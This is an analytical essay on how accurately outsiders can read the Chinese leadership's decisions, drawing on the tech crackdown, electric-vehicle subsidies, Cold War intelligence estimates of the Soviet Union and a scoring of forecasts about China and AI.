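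By 2024 her verdict was much harsher. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview that puts the companies' loss of market value at more than $1 trillion, she said the crackdown had produced "few, if any, positive outcomes". It seemed to have strengthened the dominant companies and scared off investors. She was judging the same 2020 decisions, but after two more years of seeing their effects. Her verdict doesn't show how foreseeable those effects were in 2020, though the risk of scaring off investors was surely easy to predict.

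### Whose decision was it?

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the American political scientist Graham Allison set out three ways to explain what a government does. The first treats the government as one person choosing the best means to its ends. The second treats its conduct as the output of large organizations following their usual procedures. The third treats its conduct as the result of bargaining among officials who want different things, and that result may be one that none of them would have chosen.

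On the first model, a single planner might have investigated Didi to keep data on Chinese passengers away from the United States. But such a planner would have done better to stop the listing beforehand, as happened with Ant, than to let foreigners buy the shares and then wipe out much of their value. On the second model, the case became a cybersecurity review because the CAC was a cybersecurity regulator. On the third, the CAC may have been asserting itself after other officials had failed to stop the listing. The odd timing favours the second and third models, so the episode is weak evidence of how well top leaders were reasoning.

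Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed a similar idea for China, known as "fragmented authoritarianism", in *Policy Making in China* (1988). Under this model, ministries and provinces have conflicting interests, so they bargain over policy and carry out central orders selectively. Perry (2024), in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*, writes that Xi has tried to replace this with what she calls "fused authoritarianism". He chairs many of the Party commissions meant to override the bargaining, and his anti-corruption campaign has punished more than four million officials.

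The more control Xi gains over officials, the less bargaining among them can excuse poor policies. Bargaining still explains a good deal, because officials below the top continue to evade central policies and Xi continues to complain about it. But the top leaders decided to keep zero-COVID through the Party Congress and then to end it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi personally stopped Ant's share sale. Responsibility for the campaign that followed is shared more evenly between him and the agencies that gained power from it.

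### Electric cars, judged in four different years

After the 2001 research programme, the central government began electric vehicle pilot projects in ten cities in 2009 and soon expanded them to 25, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In 2012 the State Council set targets of 500,000 electric and plug-in hybrid cars by 2015 and five million by 2020. Assessments of the policy changed greatly over the next dozen years.

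| Year | State of the industry | Verdict at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About 40,000 electric vehicles on the road | The government can't command progress |
| 2015 | About 220,000, less than half the target | A rare and embarrassing miss |
| 2020 | About $100 billion spent since 2009; few exports to rich countries | Enthusiasm is "a bit premature" |
| 2024 | About $231 billion spent by the end of 2023; 70 percent of world production | Chinese companies have moved ahead |

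The first verdict is the headline of Quartz's *Even the Chinese government can't command progress on electric cars*. By the end of 2012, only seven of the 25 pilot cities had put the required 1,000 electric vehicles on the road, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Round Two on Electric Cars*. The second verdict comes from HKS Student Policy Review, a Harvard student publication. Scott Kennedy, one of the best-informed foreign analysts of the industry, gave the last two. He wrote in CSIS's *The Coming NEV War?* in November 2020 that Chinese companies had not leapt ahead of their foreign rivals, but concluded in CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024) that they had.

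An observer in 2015 could have cited China's support for electric cars as proof that Beijing wastes money on fantasies. The results had changed by 2024, but the planners' original reasoning was no better or worse than before. They had quite good reasons for the policy, since they wanted to import less oil, reduce air pollution and depend less on Western technology. Electric cars could therefore have been worth supporting even if China had never led the world in making them.

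China's leaders were also lucky with electric cars. Mazzocco (2023), in *China's Electric Vehicle Industry's Internationalization*, told a commission of the US Congress that the subsidies happened to coincide with advances in batteries, and that established foreign carmakers dismissed the technology until recently. Hydrogen cars received similar incentives for just as long without a comparable breakthrough, which people who cite electric cars as proof of foresight seldom mention.

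One success proves little about how well a government chooses industries. For example, if it backs ten industries, each with an independent 20 percent chance of succeeding, the probability of at least one success is about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The government would probably have a success even if it chose the industries at random. We should therefore look at all the bets and what they cost. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an IMF paper, estimates that subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries cost about 4 percent of GDP a year. It also finds that industrial policy reduces the economy's productivity by about 1.2 percent by misallocating labour and capital. *Chinese Industrial Policy*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes industrial policy everywhere, cites research in which failures greatly outnumbered successes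 in aircraft and semiconductors.

Boullenois and colleagues are more favourable. They find that China achieved many of the aims of Made in China 2025, its industrial plan of a decade ago, but still trails in advanced chips and aerospace. That record is respectable but mixed, and China still can't make the chips that matter most for AI.

Kennedy thinks the long run of electric vehicle subsidies was more likely a by-product of China's system, in which support usually lasts too long and goes to too many companies, than a plot to dominate the industry. China still had some 200 electric vehicle makers in 2024, few of them profitable. If he is right, the subsidies lasted partly because the government was unable to end them, which makes them weaker evidence of patience.

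The decision also wasn't Xi's. The programme began more than a decade before he took power, and the Los Angeles Times (2018) gives much of the credit to Wan Gang, a science minister who never joined the Communist Party. The early record therefore suggests that the Chinese state of the 2000s could take up a long-term idea from an outsider, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the present leadership can.

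### Feedback at home and abroad

China's success with electric cars is weak evidence that its leaders would handle a loss of control over AI well. With cars, planners could be wrong for ten years and still recover. Annual sales figures showed whether the policy was working, hundreds of companies tried different designs, and a failed model bankrupted its maker without harming the country. Leaders would have much less chance to learn from mistakes in preventing an AI catastrophe, because a single failure might be too large to recover from.

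Leaders don't always have better information about domestic policy than about AI. During the crackdown, they depended for information on agencies that had reasons to keep quiet and on a public that couldn't complain freely. Much of the evidence about AI comes from American companies, and no Chinese ministry could have hidden the release of ChatGPT. Leaders can therefore be fairly well informed about the capabilities of American models even when they are badly informed about Chinese companies.

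It is also not clear that China's leaders are worse informed than others. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *Dictators are plagued by information problems too* that there is no good evidence that China handles information better than the United States. He was replying to Smith, who had earlier called the most powerful authoritarian leader incompetent but worried that authoritarian systems might win in the long run. Western governments also made serious mistakes over COVID-19, and China's death rate remained much lower than theirs. Few people would use an American president's record on the pandemic to judge how well he understands superintelligence.

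### The swing between control and growth

China's AI policy has swung between control and growth, which gives some evidence of how the leaders weigh the two. Singer and Sheehan argued in July 2025 that the leaders loosen control when Chinese technology and the economy look weak, and tighten it when both look strong.

| Period | View of China's technology | Economy | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
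| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Crackdown; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023 | Softer rules; larger role for the planning commission |
| Since early 2025 | Confident again after DeepSeek | Weak | Pulled both ways |

The account fits the two middle periods very well. It fits the first less well, because the economy was healthy then and only the sense of being behind can explain the light regulation. Since DeepSeek's success, confidence and the economy have implied opposite policies, so the cycle no longer gives a clear forecast. The economy grew by 5 percent in 2025, but domestic private demand stayed weak, according to the IMF (2026). Policy since then has also been mixed, with AI+ on one side and the proposed export controls on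 the other.

Many in the Party were partly mistaken when they believed, from 2020 to 2022, that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI. They relied on the wrong measures, namely Chinese companies' dominance of the world market for facial recognition and China's lead in the amount of AI research published. This mistake is more relevant to AI strategy than zero-COVID is, because it was about AI itself. But the leaders changed course within months of seeing ChatGPT.

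Singer and Sheehan also suggest that regulators may have relaxed because they had thought more carefully about chatbots. A social media post can reach millions, while a chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user. From a censor's point of view, it is sensible to judge the chatbot a smaller threat.

The cycle makes it harder to tell whether new rules reflect fear of AI. If the leaders tighten control whenever they feel strong, they will probably do so as Chinese models approach the frontier, whether or not they fear those models. If they feel behind, they may loosen the rules just when companies are rushing and accidents are more likely. Stricter rules adopted while the leaders felt behind and the economy was weak would be much better evidence that they took the danger seriously.

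### What carries over to AI

How quickly the leaders correct domestic mistakes probably does carry over to strategy, and it seems to depend on whose mistake it was. The CAC softened its unworkable draft rules for chatbots in three months. Zero-COVID lasted nine months after the experts submitted their exit plan, and the crackdown went on for about two years. Xi had taken a lot of personal credit for zero-COVID, whereas the chatbot draft was an agency's work. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that Beijing will revise ministries' AI policies more easily than policies Xi is personally identified with.

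Bad news about zero-Covid followed a similar pattern. It reached the top, but often late and with the blame directed at lower levels of government. In an internal document in late October 2022, Wu Zunyou, the chief epidemiologist of China's disease control centre, wrote that the city of Beijing's controls had "no scientific basis" but called the central government's policy "absolutely correct". Zheng's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* reports that senior officials in the richest regions also described dire conditions to the leadership. AI may be an easier subject for now, because Xi has spoken of loss of control himself, so an official who raises it isn't contradicting him. An official who said that AI+ was making the danger worse would be in a position more like Wu's, because AI+ is a central government policy.

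The concentration of decisions in one man applies most directly to AI, since Xi has the last word there too. Six loyalists followed him onto the stage at the end of the 2022 Congress. Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, in a study reviewed by Perry, describe the Party under him as an echo chamber where officials repeat his ideas instead of testing them. That makes Xi's mistakes more likely to last. But he can also reverse a policy very quickly once he changes his mind, as he did in the four weeks after 10 November 2022. If an accident convinced him that AI was dangerous, China could probably restrict its laboratories faster than most democracies could, though the officials carrying out the order might get as little warning as hospitals did in 2022.

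## How accurate have outside readings of governments been?

Outsiders rarely learn whether they have read a closed government correctly, though archives, defectors and former officials sometimes reveal this. Godwin and Miller could check their reading of Chinese warnings against whether China attacked, but Beijing had wanted others to understand those warnings. Hidden plans are harder to read, and the best-documented attempts are American judgements of the Soviet Union. Historians have studied the failures more than the successes, so these cases show more about how such readings go wrong than about how often they do.

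### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships carried a growing volume of military supplies to Cuba. On 19 September the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved an estimate of Soviet intentions. They believed the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They wrote that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

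Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, defended its reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). The CIA's inspector general had reviewed the reports from observers in Cuba and found eight that might have referred to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of them should have caught an analyst's attention, but none had arrived by 19 September.

Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from precedent. They judged that Soviet leaders would not take such a risk in Cuba, because they had been cautious in earlier crises and must have known how strongly Americans felt about the island. Kent admitted that his analysts "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". They were right about the danger, since Khrushchev backed down on 28 October, but wrong to assume that he saw it. Kent suspected that Khrushchev had mistaken American restraint over the Bay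 of Pigs, the Berlin Wall and Laos for weakness.

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that the other side reasons as we do. Kent's analysts had studied the Soviet Union for years, and it irritated him when critics told them to see the world through Soviet eyes. But they assumed that Khrushchev knew what they knew about American opinion. Smith (2007) concludes in *The Perils of Analysis* that awareness of mental traps is not enough to avoid them.

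Kent also wrote that analysts normally assume a foreign leader is sane, has to consult others, knows his country's traditional interests and is well informed. With Xi, the least certain of these assumptions are that he has to consult others and that he is well informed.

The lack of sightings should not have reassured anyone much. CIA officials noted in a cable (*Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*) that the Soviets might be able to hide developments once Cuba's new anti-aircraft missiles were working. John McCone, the agency's director, suspected that nuclear missiles were coming, but he had little beyond intuition to support this.

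The estimate was still more useful than a simple prediction that the Soviets would not put missiles in Cuba, because the analysts had also written that doing so would show a far greater Soviet willingness to take risks. Their readers therefore knew what to conclude when photographs showed the missiles there.

### Team B, 1976

American analysts then made the opposite mistake and underestimated Soviet nuclear forces. In 1964 they expected the Soviet Union to have between 400 and 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. The former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff explains in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the analysts thought Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. He finds that assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted deterrence and had chosen to build more than 1,000.

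By the mid-1970s critics of détente thought the CIA was still too relaxed about the Soviet threat. In 1976 its director, George Bush, let a panel of outsiders led by the historian Richard Pipes draw its own conclusions from the same data. The panel, which became known as Team B, acknowledged in its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that its members had been chosen for their "more somber view" of the threat. It accused the CIA of mirror-imaging and argued that Soviet leaders, unlike American ones, believed a nuclear war could be fought and won.

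| Team B's judgement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | 235 |
| Civilian needs were unlikely to restrain strategic forces | Moscow had just slowed its military spending, and did not speed it up again for nine years |
| Within ten years, Moscow might feel strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly | Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was urging radical disarmament |

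Team B was also worried about Soviet research into detecting submarines without using sound. American intelligence had found no working system, which puzzled the panel, given how much Moscow was spending. The panel suggested that Moscow might already have put some such systems into service without the Americans noticing. On that reasoning, the threat was confirmed whether or not anyone found a system. According to Garthoff, there was no such threat.

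Team B was right about some things. The CIA had underestimated the missile build-up, and for years it had put Soviet military spending at about half the true figure. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) credits the panel with some valid technical criticisms, but concludes that the choice of members predetermined the outcome. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the panel, arguing that some of the faults it identified, including mirror-imaging, still distort American assessments.

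Better evidence about Soviet thinking came from interviews with former Soviet officials, which a Pentagon contractor compiled in 1995. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarizes the results. Moscow did want more missiles than Washington, as Team B had said. But nearly all the officials said they had thought the Americans were preparing to strike first. A Soviet Defence Ministry study in 1968 found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it attacked first. When Leonid Brezhnev had to push a button in an exercise in 1972, he trembled and asked whether it was definitely an exercise.

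Team B had inferred aggressive intentions from the size of the Soviet arsenal, but the interviews suggest that much of the arsenal did not reflect any leader's strategy. Soviet arms manufacturers had enough political power to deliver more weapons than the armed forces requested, and they resisted cuts because workers would lose their jobs. An American observer who assumed that one decision-maker directed the build-up would have looked for a strategic purpose in missiles that were built partly to keep factories open.

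The interviews have weaknesses too, because the officials were recalling events from years earlier and had reason to present their country as defensive. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, was not entirely convinced that the manufacturers had been so important.

### The germ weapons programme

The Soviet Union was one of the first countries to join the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. A year earlier, its leaders had secretly ordered a large new programme to develop them. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* describes a programme of 40 to 50 facilities with about 65,000 staff. Many of the facilities also made medicines or veterinary products, and the buildings had few features that a satellite could pick out. Most of the scientists knew only their own part of the work.

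The best early clue came from an accident in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where people began dying of anthrax in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American analysts rejected this explanation. The State Department's secret *Intelligence Assessment* (1980) records that most agencies saw a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at a military facility in the city. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to biological weapons stocks but thought the evidence of current production was inadequate. The majority was right, and *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) later showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility.

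Outsiders knew of one Soviet biological weapons facility, but there were dozens. The scale of the program became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes, defected in October 1989. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of the program's whole civilian side, defected in 1992, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that historians have still learned far more from interviews than from declassified records.

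Soviet leaders made their own mirror-imaging mistake when they doubted that the United States had given up its germ weapons. American intelligence may have added to their doubts in the late 1960s by feeding Moscow false hints of a secret American programme.

The case also shows the risk of judging a leader's attitude to one danger from his conduct on another. Smithson reports that Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar plan for new biological weapons in 1987, the same year he signed a treaty with the United States to destroy a class of nuclear missiles. An observer who concluded from his nuclear policy that he had turned against weapons of mass destruction would have been wrong.

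A lack of evidence should count for more when outsiders would have been likely to see the thing if it existed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a secret programme, and that outsiders would have a 10 percent chance of noticing one. If they notice nothing, the observer's estimate should fall only to 28 percent. If they would have had an 80 percent chance of noticing, it should fall to 8 percent. A small Chinese team working on AGI with borrowed computers would be like the first case, and an enormous data centre would be more like the second.

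### What the analysts got right

The same American agencies had some impressive successes. In 1958 they predicted that Moscow would become more interested in serious arms control once it had a substantial force of long-range missiles. Negotiations on limiting such weapons began about ten years later. In 1961 the agencies judged that Soviet leaders neither wanted a general war nor thought a Western attack likely. Garthoff explains that they had unusual help from a spy in Moscow, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who was passing them secret Soviet military journals. The interviews later supported the judgement that Soviet leaders did not want a general war, but they suggest that Soviet fears of an American attack were stronger than the analysts thought.

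The CIA's record on the collapse of the Soviet Union is harder to judge. Critics often say the agency failed to foresee it, while The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* argues that it did. Both sides can find support, because analysts wrote a great deal about Soviet decline but could not say when or how it would end.

The agencies were usually better at observing preparations than at predicting decisions. They watched Soviet forces gather before the invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and around Poland in 1980 and 1981, where no invasion came. They could not say in any of these cases whether Moscow would use the troops. Even in Cuba, they found the missiles before the Soviets had finished installing them.

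### Leaders and intelligence agencies look for different things

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare how leaders and intelligence agencies judge a rival. She studied how Britain saw Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter administration and the later Reagan administration saw the Soviet Union.

She tested four theories about what observers rely on to judge an adversary's intentions:

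- the size and growth of its armed forces;
- its military doctrine, especially whether it is offensive or defensive;
- costly actions, such as signing a binding treaty or intervening abroad;
- whatever a particular observer finds vivid or is trained to look for.

Her own theory, which she calls selective attention, did best. Political leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on personal impressions, sometimes ignoring costly signals. Intelligence agencies concentrated on weapons, which they had the staff and expertise to count.

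Neither personal impressions of leaders nor assessments of military strength were reliably more accurate. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that he seemed a man who "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Ronald Reagan also trusted his impressions, but his growing confidence in Gorbachev turned out to be much better founded. American intelligence, which was watching a Soviet arsenal that was still huge, was slower to accept that Soviet aims had changed.

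Evidence of a government's conduct may do little to settle disagreements about its aims, as the Carter administration's debate over the Soviet Union shows. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa as part of a wider expansion, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was taking advantage of a local opportunity. Carter changed his mind sharply only after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

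These three cases are a reason to ask how someone formed their view of the Chinese government. They are too few to establish a general rule, and all of them concern democracies judging a European rival.

### Forecasts about China and AI

A few forecasts about China and AI can now be scored, although deciding what counts as a miss takes some judgement. *On the Accuracy*, a CIA journal article, gives the hypothetical example of an estimate of 500 missiles when the true number is 510. Most people would call that estimate right, but it is less clear how large an error would make it wrong.

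In the spring of 2023, many Western commentators thought that content rules would cripple Chinese language models. That June, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued more carefully in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, that political controls and limited access to chips would help keep Chinese developers behind. A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described in *Situational Awareness* how Beijing would respond once it took AGI seriously. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which China's leader commits fully to AI development in mid-2026. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China made the last forecast below after Xi's speech in Shanghai.

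| Claim | Date | Result by December 2026 | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content rules will help keep Chinese models behind | June 2023 | Largely wrong; the best are only months behind | How much the rules hold them back |
| China can "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms" | June 2024 | It has not outbuilt the US | Theft, and what Beijing would do if it expected AGI soon |
| China's leader "commits fully to the big AI push he had previously tried to avoid" | April 2025, about mid-2026 | No public sign of it | Whether he has decided in secret |
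| Beijing will test capabilities more and set stricter release rules | July 2026 | Companies register open models; no binding capability tests | Whether the tests will follow |

The strongest predictions in 2023 were based on the assumption that the CAC's unworkable draft rules were settled state policy, but the CAC soon softened them. Developers also found that they could train a model on a wide range of material and then teach it to avoid certain subjects, with little harm to its mathematics or programming. Toner and her co-authors were more accurate about chips, which are still scarce in China.

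Aschenbrenner's forecast is difficult to score because it was conditional. He expected "extraordinary efforts" from the Communist Party if and when it recognised the importance of AGI, so a lack of such efforts could just mean that it hasn't done so yet. He was right to warn Americans against complacency. In June 2024 he rated Chinese models as "at best on par with the second tier of US labs" and expected China to become a serious competitor, which it did. But DeepSeek closed much of the gap within eight months, without the vast building programme he expected. Outsiders can't properly score his forecast of theft, since a successful thief would keep it secret.

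*AI 2027* is easier to check because it gives numbers, though it offers them as one plausible story rather than a firm prediction. In its account of mid-2026, the Party is "starting to feel the AGI", almost half of China's AI computing power goes to a single group of researchers, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to one site beside a nuclear power station. It was roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. On a generous reading, Xi's Shanghai speech in July also marks the moment he began to feel the AGI, but almost any new official interest in AI would fit that phrase.

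The chip figures are a better test, and so far they look wrong. A transfer on that scale would be hard to hide, because Alibaba and Tencent publish accounts, their customers would lose computing power, and satellites could watch the site. The absence of any sign is fairly strong evidence that it hasn't happened. It is much weaker evidence that Xi hasn't privately decided to pursue AGI less conspicuously. The scenario sets the theft of an American model in early 2027, so that part can't be tested yet.

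The forecasts from 2023 to 2025 all overestimated the Chinese state's role. The earlier ones predicted that censorship would hold companies back, and the later ones predicted that the state would take them over. Beijing has censored, subsidized and supervised its AI companies, but it has mostly left them to build the models. Schaefer's forecast has been more accurate so far, perhaps because she already followed the regulator closely and was predicting its next step only a few months ahead.
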